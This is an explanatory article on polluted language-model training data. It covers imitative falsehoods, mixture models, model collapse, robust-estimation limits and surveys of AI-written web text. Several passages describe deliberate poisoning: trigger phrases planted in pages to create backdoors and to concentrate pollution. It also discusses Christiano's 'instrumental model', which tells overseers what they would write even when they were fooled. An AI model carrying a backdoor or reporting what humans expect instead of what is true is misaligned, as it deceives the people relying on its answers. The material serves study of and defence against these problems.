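# Polluted training data and how to get the intended model from it

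## The intended model and the kinds of data pollution

Polluted training data are data that teach a machine-learning model something other than what its developers want. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from web text, which includes factual mistakes, spam, the output of earlier models, examples of behavior the model should not copy, and occasionally pages planted to do harm. A model trained to reproduce this text will reproduce the bad parts along with the good unless its developers add something the text does not supply. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied parts of this problem under several names, including label noise, robust statistics, data curation and data poisoning.

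An aeroplane wing produces lift by turning the flow of air. A common explanation is instead that the upper surface is longer than the lower one, so the air going over the top must move faster to meet the air from below at the trailing edge. Faster air has lower pressure, and the pressure difference lifts the wing. NASA's *Equal Transit Theory Interactive* lists this among the most widely circulated incorrect explanations, and notes that encyclopedias, web sites and even some textbooks carry wrong theories of lift. The air over the top does move faster, and the pressure there is lower, but nothing makes the two streams meet again. The upper one arrives first, and the lift calculated from the equal-transit assumption is much smaller than the lift engineers measure. Nor does a wing need a longer upper surface, since paper aeroplanes fly with flat wings and stunt pilots fly upside down with the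 longer surface underneath.

Training on pages of both sorts could produce at least two models. One explains that the wing turns the flow. The other gives the equal-transit story, because that is what usually follows such a question on the web. The first is the intended model, the one the developers want, which answers correctly and behaves well even where the training data are wrong. The second is what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the instrumental model, which fits the data by predicting the output of the process that produced them, including its mistakes.

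The instrumental model may still have learned the right aerodynamics. It gives the usual incorrect answer when prompted with the question alone, but if prompted with the opening lines of a NASA page that corrects the error, it continues with the correction, because such pages contain one. The intended and instrumental models give the same output on every question that the corpus answers correctly, so tests on those questions cannot distinguish them. They differ only where the data are wrong, and there the instrumental model fits the data better. It may also be the simpler of the two to learn.

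### What the training objective rewards

To build a language model, developers first collect, clean and standardise raw text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they filter out harmful content, delete duplicates and try to improve representation across topics and sources. They then begin pretraining, the long first stage of training on a large corpus. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After many such steps, the model can continue almost any text plausibly.

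The quantity that pretraining lowers is the cross-entropy loss, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write as an average over the training distribution. With $r$ for the distribution of text in the corpus and $\hat{p}$ for the model's distribution, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim r}[-\log \hat{p}(x)] = H(r) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, \hat{p}).$$

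The entropy $H(r)$ depends only on the corpus, so no model can change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from the corpus and is zero only when $\hat{p} = r$. Neither term involves the world the text describes.

Suppose, for illustration, that 70 of every 100 pages on lift give the equal-transit story and 30 give the correct account. A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of about 0.61 (in natural-log units) when choosing between them. A model that puts 0.99 on the correct account has an average loss of about 3.23. Pretraining reduces this loss, so it pushes the second model towards the first, even though the second is better informed.

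In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called false answers that have high likelihood on the training distribution "imitative falsehoods". They distinguished these from plain failures to learn, such as when the 2020 model GPT-3 answered 14812 to 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). More training of the same sort should fix that error, but not an answer that the corpus itself favours. Their test had 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, on topics such as superstitions, medical myths and law. The best model they tested answered 58% of them truthfully, against 94% for a human participant with internet access, and within model families the largest models were generally the least truthful. However, they selected 437 of the questions because the largest GPT-3 tended to get them wrong, which biases the test against that model. They also accepted that models might get some questions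 wrong for reasons unrelated to imitation.

Some false statements have causes other than pollution. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that matches its corpus well will make errors even if the corpus contains none. When a fact follows no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, the model has to guess if it hasn't seen the fact often enough. For example, if 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear exactly once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

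Post-training shapes the pretrained model into an assistant. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or correct a sample of the model's outputs, and the developers train the model towards the outputs that people preferred. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, call post-training a "layer of manners" on top of what the model has already learned. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which post-training reduced some imitative falsehoods, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But ratings are also data and can be polluted too. If the people who rate answers about wings believe in equal transit, the instrumental model again scores better than the intended one.

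The evidence on recent models is mixed. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that they come close to the human baseline on a newer, two-choice version of TruthfulQA. It also gives a reason to discount such scores, since a simple classifier that never saw the questions picked the correct answers with 68.9% accuracy from six surface features, such as length and the number of negations. On a less familiar subject, *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) tested people and language models on 28 statements about autism. People gave wrong responses 36.2% of the time and the models, pooled, 44.8%. The models did better on myths that the scientific literature has widely debunked, and worse on myths about the social and emotional capacities of autistic people. This is roughly what one would expect if a model drops an error when its data contain enough corrections, though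 a single questionnaire cannot establish the cause.

### The data as a mixture

Statisticians usually write polluted data as a mixture of two sources, a model that goes back to Peter Huber. Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples*, use it in the form

$$r = (1 - \epsilon)\,q + \epsilon\, z,$$

or in words: observed = (1 − ε) × intended + ε × polluting source. Here $q$ is the distribution the developers would like to learn from, $z$ is everything else, and ε is the pollution rate, the share of training examples that are polluted. Since the loss is lowest at $\hat{p} = r$, a larger sample brings the model closer to the mixture and no closer to $q$. Gligić and Farahi compare the situation with early work on ancient DNA, where modern DNA from excavators and laboratory staff got into the samples and biased the analysis towards the ancestry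 of whoever had contaminated them.

A low pollution rate over the whole corpus says little about any one question. Write $q(c)$ and $z(c)$ for how often each source takes up a topic $c$. The rate that matters for that topic is

$$\epsilon_c = \frac{\epsilon\, z(c)}{(1-\epsilon)\,q(c) + \epsilon\, z(c)}.$$

If 1% of the corpus is polluted, but the polluting source covers the topic 200 times as often as the clean one, then about two-thirds of the pages on that topic are bad (ε_c ≈ 0.67). The damage also depends on whether the bad pages give the same wrong answer. If ε_c = 0.8 and the errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each wrong answer gets a probability of 0.08 and the correct one still leads with 0.2. If all the bad pages give the same wrong answer, that answer gets a probability of 0.8 and overtakes the correct one.

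The formula also shows why a developer cannot correct the corpus using the corpus alone. Training reveals only $r$, and many combinations of $q$, $z$ and ε produce the same $r$. In the invented example, the pages on lift fit two hypotheses equally well: that the correct account is true and 70% of pages are polluted, or that equal transit is true and 30% are polluted. To choose between them, a developer needs information from outside the mixture, such as a wind-tunnel measurement or a reason to trust NASA over a homework site.

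### Six kinds of pollution

What counts as $z$ varies a good deal, and a correction that suits one kind may do nothing for another.

| Kind | Example | What it does to the model | Correction usually tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Arithmetic slips that differ from page to page | Spreads some probability over many wrong answers | More data; removal of garbled pages |
| Systematic error | The equal-transit account of lift | Produces the same wrong answer each time | Trusted examples, source labels or an explicit model of the errors |
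| Skewed coverage | A crawl that reaches few pages in some language | Weakens answers on whatever the crawl missed | New weights for the sources; collection of missing material |
| AI-written text | Chatbot articles in a later crawl | Thins out rare cases and passes on an older model's mistakes | Detection and filtering; use of older or verified human text |
| Examples of unwanted behaviour | Harmful code offered as ordinary help | Can spread bad conduct beyond the examples | Filtering; instructions added to the examples; post-training |
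| Deliberate poison | Planted pages that pair a trigger phrase with harmful output | Can create a backdoor: behaviour that appears only with the trigger | Checks on where documents came from; searches for hidden triggers |

Random errors can't be predicted from the input, whereas systematic errors follow a pattern that a model can learn to reproduce. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested both kinds on small models trained from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He compared the probability of the correct solution with that of all the wrong solutions his error generator could have written, so a model that only copied frequencies would score 50%. With random errors, the largest model, which had 86 million parameters, scored 59.0%, a modest advantage for the truth that the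 smaller models did not show. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, models of every size scored between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. Correct solutions had a slight advantage over one false rule of a different design, so consistency alone does not determine whether a model favors the truth.

Systematic errors can start from a very small mistake. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s, where scanning software had joined words from neighbouring columns. A later translation error probably helped the term spread, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. Given snippets of the old papers, GPT-3 consistently completed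 them with the term, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Snoswell and colleagues think the term most likely entered the training data through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many training sets draw on.

Common Crawl also illustrates skewed coverage, where each page may be accurate but the selection is still misleading. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) quotes the archive's main engineer, who rejects the claim that it contains the entire web and calls its share "very, very small". A model trained on the archive learns what is common in it. In the mixture formula, $z$ is then whichever source is overrepresented, so we have to decide what share would be right before we can state a pollution rate.

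People publish text written by AI models, and it ends up in the corpora used to train later ones. Pew Research Center's *Weekly Roundup* reports signs of AI writing on one in ten webpages sampled in July 2026. Burden and colleagues use hats to illustrate one danger. If 1% of people wear red hats and the rest wear blue ones, a random sample of 20 people has about an 82% chance of containing no red hats. A model trained on a sample without red hats writes only about blue ones. When its output is added to the next corpus, red hats become rarer there, and the next sample is even more likely to miss them. Model collapse is this loss of rare cases and variety over generations of models trained on the output of earlier ones. Real training samples are larger than the one in this example, but anything rare enough still tends to disappear in the same way.

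A document can show unwanted behaviour without containing any factual error. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On that view, an example of bad conduct is also evidence about which character the assistant is. A blog summary of the proposal, *Anthropic Proposes Persona Selection Model to Explain AI Assistant Behavior* (2026), reports that training on harmful code without context makes a model behave maliciously, and that the effect disappears when the prompts explicitly ask for such code. Inoculation prompting applies this by adding to the training examples an instruction that asks for the behaviour they show, so that the model does not learn it as its default.

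Poison is pollution that someone plants deliberately to affect the model. Krestnikov observes that attackers choose corruption that is coordinated and internally consistent. He imitated it with consistent false rules, and his small models did not filter them out. The pollution rate ε is a poor guide to this danger, because an attacker can put the same trigger in every planted page and choose one that almost no other page contains, which brings ε_c close to 1 while ε stays near zero.

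Benchmark leakage, which developers often call data contamination, is a separate problem from pollution, which damages the model itself. Leakage occurs when test questions get into the training data. The model's score then overstates its ability, even when every leaked answer is correct.

### What a developer can add

Developers cannot tell from the mixture alone which part is intended, so every correction uses outside information. They can supply this information in five ways, which they often combine.

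- They can remove documents. A filter is a rule or classifier that discards documents before training, and a good one lowers ε. It can also discard good text: a keyword filter against "vegetative electron microscopy" would delete the articles that expose the term, and one against equal transit would delete NASA's correction.
- They can mark documents. A conditioning tag is text or a token that states a document's source or quality. The model still learns from the homework site, but it learns the site's habits under a separate label, and the developers then ask for answers under the label they trust.
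- They can model the errors. If they know or can estimate how the polluting source turns right answers into wrong ones, they can build that step into the training loss and fit the answers that lie behind the mistakes.
- They can supply trusted examples. A trusted sample is a small set that someone has checked well enough to treat as correct. Gligić and Farahi give every item an automatic and possibly unreliable score for whether it belongs to $q$, audit a small random subset, and use the errors they find there to correct estimates over the whole pool.
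- They can favour some models in advance. A prior is whatever makes one model likelier than another before the data count, such as simplicity, the training method or an explicit assumption about the errors. Every training run has one whether or not anybody chose it, and a prior towards simplicity helps only if the intended model is simpler than the instrumental model.

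## Why more data does not remove systematic errors

Collecting more text reduces the kind of error that comes from having a small sample. In the invented corpus, 70 of every 100 pages on lift give the equal-transit story. A developer who samples 100 pages will estimate that share with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. The standard error falls to about 0.46 points with 10,000 pages and about 0.05 with a million. The extra pages only make the developer more certain that the share is 70%.

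Pretraining does the same thing for every kind of sentence at once. Given documents $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it looks for the model with the highest average log-probability, and by the law of large numbers that average approaches its expected value under the corpus distribution $r$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \hat{p}(x_i) \;\to\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim r}[\log \hat{p}(x)].$$

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, so a model flexible enough to represent $r$ converges to the whole mixture $(1-\epsilon)q + \epsilon z$. What separates it from the clean part is

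$$r - q = \epsilon\,(z - q),$$

and $n$ does not appear in it.

### Errors that cancel

A model that has matched the mixture can still answer better than the people who wrote it, depending on how the developers sample its answers. Sampling at temperature τ means raising each answer's probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling, so τ = 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged and a lower τ favours the most likely answer. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that if a single source answers at random some of the time and correctly otherwise, a low enough temperature always makes the model outperform the source.

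Suppose there are ten possible answers, and the source picks one at random 80% of the time and gives the correct one otherwise. It then gives the correct answer with probability 0.28 and each wrong answer with probability 0.08. A model trained on this source is right 28% of the time at temperature τ = 1 and about 94% of the time at τ = 0.25. But if the source gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 reduces the model's accuracy from 20% to about 0.4%.

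In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the favourable case, in which errors are independent. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on text about fictional entities written by simulated experts, each of whom knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of queries correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

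As Abreu and colleagues point out, people who are not experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote won't always work. A model can still do better than all its sources if people mostly write about what they know. For two experts $a$ and $b$, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a|x) - g(b|x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r_x(f_a)$ is how well $a$ answers question $x$, and $g(a|x)$ is the probability that a text on $x$ comes from $a$. In words, whoever is better on a question should also write more about it. This probably fails for lift, which many people explain without having studied aerodynamics. More pages from the same mix of writers would not change that.

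### Christiano's argument

In 2021 Christiano gave a more general reason to expect the instrumental model. He imagined training a model to watch a few days of video and answer questions such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. To make the training data, people look at what happened next and write down the answers.

Here both the intended model and the instrumental model contain a model of the world. The intended model translates its world model into language, while the instrumental model uses its world model to predict what the people will write down, even if somebody has fooled them. Christiano had two reasons to think that training would produce the instrumental model.

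A simplicity prior can favour the instrumental model over the intended one, because it halves a model's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. In Christiano's example, the shared world model takes a trillion bits, the intended model's translation takes 10,000 more, and the instrumental model's extra part takes only 1,000, so the prior favours the instrumental model by a factor of $2^{9000}$. A good enough world model already contains people and their use of language, so the instrumental model only has to point to the answers those people give, whereas the intended model has to specify what words mean. Christiano chose the numbers for illustration, and he was unsure whether the translation has a shorter form.

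The other reason does not depend on simplicity. If developers keep collecting data without addressing the mistakes, the instrumental model's advantage from fitting the wrong answers grows, while the prior stays fixed. Training therefore eventually favours the instrumental model, even if the prior favoured the intended one.

### How quickly a prior runs out

We can put numbers on this second reason. Let $B$ be the prior advantage of the intended model in bits. After $n$ examples, each with a question $x_i$ and a recorded answer $y_i$, Bayes' rule gives

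$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{intended} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{instrumental} \mid \text{data})} = B - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{instrumental})}{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{intended})}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $B$ is 10,000 and that all the questions are yes-or-no. People record the wrong answer to 1% of them, and the instrumental model can predict exactly which ones. To be generous to the intended model, let it know the error rate, so that it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 and the other answer 0.01. It then loses 0.0145 bits on each correct label and 6.64 bits on each wrong one, which averages out to

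$$h(0.01) = -0.01\log_2 0.01 - 0.99\log_2 0.99 \approx 0.081 \text{ bits per example.}$$

The instrumental model loses nothing, since it predicts every label, so the prior advantage is gone after 10,000 / 0.0808 ≈ 124,000 examples.

| Errors in the labels | Extra loss of the intended model per example | Examples until its advantage is gone | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, predictable | 0.081 bits | about 124,000 | about 1,240 |
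| 0.1%, predictable | 0.0114 bits | about 877,000 | about 877 |
| 20%, random | 0 | never | no limit |

When errors are random, neither model can predict which labels are wrong. At an error rate of 20%, both lose 0.72 bits per example, so the prior advantage stays at 10,000 bits however much data is added. Predictability therefore matters more than frequency here, and a corpus with 20% random errors is safer in this respect than one with 0.1% predictable errors. If predictable errors become ten times rarer, the advantage lasts for only about seven times as many examples, because the intended model loses more bits on each error and fewer wrong labels are enough to use up the advantage.

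Most real mistakes are only partly predictable. Suppose the 1% of wrong labels all fall on one-tenth of the questions, where people are wrong 10% of the time, and nothing predicts which of those questions they get wrong. A model that has learned this gains only 0.034 bits per example over the intended model and overtakes it after about 295,000 examples. That would do little harm, because 90% of the labels on those questions are still correct, so the model's most likely answer is correct too. For yes-or-no questions, the most likely answer becomes wrong only on questions the model can recognise as ones people get wrong more than half the time.

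The model also has to be able to predict the errors. Krestnikov tested this with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong solutions, and he varied the method for choosing which one to include in the corpus. When the choice was random, the correct solution got 54.5% to 56.8% of the probability, compared with about 50% if the models had copied the frequencies in the corpus. When the choice depended on one visible digit, a pattern the models could learn, the correct solution got 43.1% to 44.7%. When the choice followed a fixed rule that was too hard for the models to learn, the results were about the same as for a random choice.

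Even with the learnable rule, the correct solution was still more likely than the particular wrong one in the corpus, and Krestnikov could not tell whether the models had moved towards the false system or were just less confident. When errors are consistent, their frequency also matters. In his smaller models, when 60% of the solutions followed one false rule, the model rated the false solution as more likely in 72% of pairs, and at 80%, it did so in 90%.

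### How closely real training follows the argument

The calculation treats training as a choice between two finished models, made by Bayes' rule. Real training adjusts one set of parameters in many small steps and then stops. Christiano treated this as roughly equivalent to a prior that favours parameters close to their starting values. Even if that is right, we don't know how many bits such a prior adds for or against the intended model. The 10,000 above is a made-up figure.

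Data are also finite. A fine-tuning set of 20,000 examples with 1% predictable errors would use up only about 1,600 of the 10,000 bits. A web corpus is far larger, but the errors that matter for a given question may come from a few thousand pages.

The best evidence that a model need not copy all the mistakes in its training data comes from experiments on weak-to-strong generalization. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) fine-tuned strong pretrained models on labels from weaker models. If a strong model learned only to predict its teacher's labels, it would be about as accurate as the teacher. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model supervised by a GPT-2-level model instead recovers a substantial part of the performance gap between them.

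Theorists usually explain how a student model can outperform its teacher by assuming that the student has more capacity, has heavier or different regularisation (a penalty on some solutions), or stops training before it has fully learned the teacher's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) presents a theory in which the student improves on the teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes, and reports that the gain correlates with how much the two models disagree. These explanations are compatible with Christiano's argument, which assumes that the model can predict the mistakes and is trained enough to do so.

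A model trained on wrong labels may also still represent the right answers internally. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested this by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on correct labels. The probe reached 72% accuracy on the original strong models and 78% on strong models first fine-tuned on a weaker model's flawed labels. Fine-tuning on the flawed labels therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. For comparison, fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

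However, the same paper gives a reason not to rely on these results. Its strong models had no pretraining in imitating weak models, and the weak models' errors may have been harder for larger strong models to copy. Future models trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so people's errors would be easier for them to copy. The experiments may therefore understate the problem when people are the teachers, which is the case Christiano was worried about.

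### Christiano's proposed remedies

Christiano suggested changing the learning process so that simplicity no longer favours the instrumental model. The network would have one world model and two output parts, or heads. One head gives the real answer and the other predicts what a person would answer. Write $N$ for the trillion bits of the world model. Learning then has two stages:

1. Specify both heads and half of the world model, at a cost of $N/2 + 11{,}000$ bits. This half says nothing about how people answer questions.
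2. Fill in the rest of the world model, on the condition that the two heads agree on a set of questions with carefully checked answers.

The condition saves bits because very few possible world models satisfy it. If people use language correctly in only one in $2^{10{,}000}$ of the ways they might behave, then requiring agreement supplies 10,000 of the bits needed to describe people. The second stage then takes $N/2 - 10{,}000$ bits, and the total is $N + 1{,}000$, the same as for the instrumental model alone. The intended model needs extra bits to specify what words mean, but it saves as many when describing people, because much about how they will answer can be inferred from what words mean.

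This only removes the intended model's disadvantage. To favour the intended model, Christiano added a second way of labelling data. In the simple process, a person answers the question. In the careful process, developers use camera footage, answers from many people and help from other AI systems to work out what happened. The heads have to agree on a small dataset where the simple process gets everything right. The first head also has to fit a larger dataset, including cases where the simple process made a mistake and the careful one caught it. In his example, it takes 1,000 bits to predict the simple process and 2,000 to predict the careful one.

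| First head | Second head | Bits beyond the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Real answer | Predicts simple labels | 11,000 − 10,000 = 1,000 |
| Real answer | Predicts careful labels | 12,000 − 10,000 = 2,000 |
| Predicts careful labels | Real answer | 12,000 − 10,000 = 2,000 |
| Predicts careful labels | Predicts careful labels | 2,000 |
| Predicts simple labels | Anything | Does not fit the larger dataset |

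The pair in the table with the lowest total bits has the intended model as its first head. The table leaves out a dangerous pair, in which the first head predicts the careful labels and the second predicts the simple ones. Specifying this pair takes at least 2,000 bits, but its total is reduced if agreement between the two kinds of label is surprising. Christiano's scheme requires that reduction to be less than 1,000 bits, which he thought plausible because the two processes would normally give the same answer.

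All of this assumes that the training labels never contradict the intended model, which no real dataset can guarantee. Christiano therefore aimed for labels without any mistakes that the model could identify. For example, a person counting the chairs in a room may miss a hidden one. This does no harm if the model doesn't know about the chair either, but it is a problem if the model knows about the chair and can predict that the person will miss it. Christiano suggested asking people to compare pairs of answers and keeping only the comparisons where they are confident that one answer is better.

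Christiano called these assumptions somewhat heroic. He described the work as very much in progress and thought the specifics were unlikely to hold up. He worried that predicting the simple labels might be just as complicated as predicting the careful ones. He also worried that training could make the heads agree by turning one into a copy of the other, which limits how many bits the condition can save. He did not know whether the problem was a core difficulty of alignment or a relatively unimportant special case.

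### Preferences and mistakes

A related problem is inferring what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases. The person's behaviour, or policy, is $\pi = p(R)$. An observer who knows $\pi$ perfectly still has to work out which part comes from the wants and which from the biases, much as one has to separate $q$ from $z$ in a corpus.

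Behaviour alone cannot settle it, because for any reward function there is some planner that produces the observed behaviour. The usual response is to prefer the simplest explanation. But Armstrong and Mindermann give three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
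- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation of the person's behaviour has to produce $\pi$, and a short program can build each of these three from $\pi$, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest explanation. Also, if $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, then so does $(-p, -R)$, which is almost the same length. For example, somebody who keeps missing trains may want to catch them and plan badly, or may want to miss them and plan against her own wishes.

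This matters if a machine acts on the reward it infers. Without assumptions about the planner, whatever the machine does, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and makes the machine's actions at least half as bad as the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that cannot be learned from observing them.

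The paper's weak point is that it only conjectures that the reasonable explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. In support, it argues that human biases are complicated. In experiments on anchoring, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The paper adds that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer what people want from how they behave.

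One reply is that the reasonable explanation may be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, since the behaviour is complex too. If so, the absurd explanations are slightly longer, because they are built from the reasonable one. The argument may also imply that simplicity is useless in physics, which few people believe, since we could "explain" the universe by putting its whole history into the initial conditions and having laws that do nothing.

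*Preferences and biases, the information argument* makes the same case without the absurd explanations. It argues that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does, so the extra information must come from another source. I don't think this settles the question, because a short program can contain information that its output lacks. For example, a short physical law can generate a history and also determine what would have happened under different conditions.

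The sign flip is harder to answer. Simplicity might favour the unflipped version, but only by the few bits it takes to write the minus signs, and more data can never increase that advantage. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that theories that make identical predictions keep the same relative probability forever. This is harmless for prediction, because either theory will do, but a machine that acts on somebody's preferences would do opposite things under the two versions. More data counts against the intended model in Christiano's case, but here it has no effect.

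### The one-half limit

Robust statistics is the study of what can be estimated from partly corrupted data when the polluting source can be anything. If at least half the data are corrupt and we know nothing else, we cannot identify the clean part.

To see why, take two candidates for the clean distribution, $q_1$ and $q_2$, and a pollution rate of one-half. If the truth is $q_1$, the polluting source can produce $q_2$. If the truth is $q_2$, it can produce $q_1$. Both cases give the same corpus,

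$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}q_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}q_2,$$

so no method can tell them apart, even with unlimited data. A higher pollution rate only makes this easier for the polluting source. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, state the general version, in which estimation is impossible if every sample has at least a one-half chance of being corrupt.

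This doesn't contradict the result with simulated experts who were wrong 80% of the time, because their errors were independent, which is extra information. Without that information, we can at best get a list of candidates that includes one close to the truth. Statisticians call this list-decodable learning. For example, if a quarter of the data are clean, the other three-quarters could contain three false versions that are equally convincing. A small trusted sample can be enough to choose among the candidates.

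Staying below one-half makes estimation possible, but it does not make the error go away. For the mean of a $d$-dimensional Gaussian distribution, the best achievable squared error is of order

$$\frac{d}{n} + \epsilon^2.$$

More data reduces the sampling error but not the error caused by corruption. In one dimension with 10% corruption, the two errors are equal at 100 samples, and beyond that more data helps very little.

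Classification error has a similar floor. Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, let an adversary replace a share η of the training examples with anything. Even with unlimited data, the best guarantee is an error rate of η for a classifier that may randomise its answers and 2η for one that may not. If 1% of the examples are corrupt, these guarantees are 1% and 2%. The factor of two arises because a classifier that fits the corrupted data well can still be wrong on a share η of the remaining clean examples and on all the clean examples the adversary removed.

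These are worst cases, and ordinary web pollution is rarely that well organised. But the same theory also says when extra data are worth having. If the sources have different and known corruption rates, Chaudhuri and colleagues show that for bounded data the best achievable squared error is proportional to

$$\min_{t}\left(\frac{1}{\text{number of samples with corruption rate at most } t} + t^2\right).$$

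Suppose a developer has 1,000 samples with a corruption rate of 1% and a million with a rate of 30%. Using only the cleaner samples gives an error of 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011. Using everything gives an error of about 0.09, roughly 80 times as much. The developer should throw away the million samples, but can only know this after finding out how corrupt each source is.

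## Measuring how polluted a corpus is

A developer can seldom check every document in a source, so the usual way to find its pollution rate is a survey:

1. Define the pollution precisely enough that two people would sort the same documents in the same way.
2. Draw documents at random from the corpus.
3. Judge each one, by hand or with an automatic detector.
4. Estimate how often the judge is wrong, and correct the result.
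5. Report the rate separately for each source and period, because the overall rate may describe none of them well.

Text written by AI is the best-studied case, because detectors make the third step easy. Whether such text counts as pollution depends on the intended model. Several groups have recently measured the share of AI-written text, and their estimates range from 10% to about half.

### A survey of Common Crawl

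Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a detector that scores a page from 0 (human-written) to 1 (AI-written), and counted the pages that scored at least 0.2, which made up 10% of the July 2026 sample. With 10,000 pages, the sampling error is only about 0.6 percentage points either way, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the detector.

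The rate varies a lot by source. In the 2026 samples, the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The .gov figure represents about five of 669 pages. The detector had flagged 0.4% of .gov pages in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so we would expect about three false alarms among the 669. The .gov samples from 2024 and 2025 had slightly higher rates, between 1.4% and 1.7%, so government sites probably contain some AI text.

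A crawl also mixes new pages with old ones that no chatbot could have written. In July 2026, the detector flagged 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But Pew Research Center, which ran the survey, found a publication date in the code of only 10% to 15% of pages, so the 35% comes from at most 1,500 pages, which are not a random sample. Blogs and news sites probably state a date more often than shops do, and they may use AI at a different rate.

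We can check whether the two figures are consistent. If 35% of all pages published since ChatGPT were AI-written, and those AI-written pages made up 10% of the crawl, then pages published since ChatGPT would make up about 29% of the crawl. If the real proportion is much higher, dated pages must contain more AI text than undated ones.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Let $a$ be the false-alarm rate, the share of human-written pages that the detector flags, and $s$ the catch rate, the share of AI-written pages that it flags. If the true rate is ε, the share of pages flagged is

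$$f = s\,\epsilon + a\,(1-\epsilon), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \epsilon = \frac{f-a}{s-a}.$$

The old crawls provide an estimate of $a$. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from 2021, when there was very little AI text on the web. Pangram 3.3, a commercial detector from the same company, flagged very few of the early pages, which supports treating the 1% as mistakes. With $f = 0.10$ and $a = 0.01$, the corrected rate is

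- 0.09 / 0.89 ≈ 10% if the detector catches 90% of AI text
- 0.09 / 0.69 ≈ 13% if it catches 70%.

The catch rate is harder to measure, because nobody has a list of the AI-written pages on the web. Researchers have to test the detector on texts they know a model wrote, which may differ from what people publish. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured a catch rate of 89.9% for Open Pangram on fully AI-written English text. The rate fell to 72.5% when they dropped a test set that overlapped with the detector's training data. They used a different score threshold from the survey above, so their rates can't be applied to it directly, but they are close to the two in the example. There, somebody who missed the overlap would report about 10% instead of nearly 13%.

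False-alarm rates don't transfer well either. Visokay and colleagues set the detector's threshold to flag 1% of the human-written texts in a benchmark. It then flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022. The rate was 2.2% on .edu pages, 5.2% on .com pages and 28.5% on pages that mix English with another language. The false alarms also clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates set off the detector.

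Each source therefore needs its own correction. Suppose the detector flags 4% of a sample of .edu pages. The formula gives a negative share of AI text if we use the overall false-alarm rate of 4.5%, but about 2.6% if we use the .edu rate of 2.2% and a catch rate of 72.5%.

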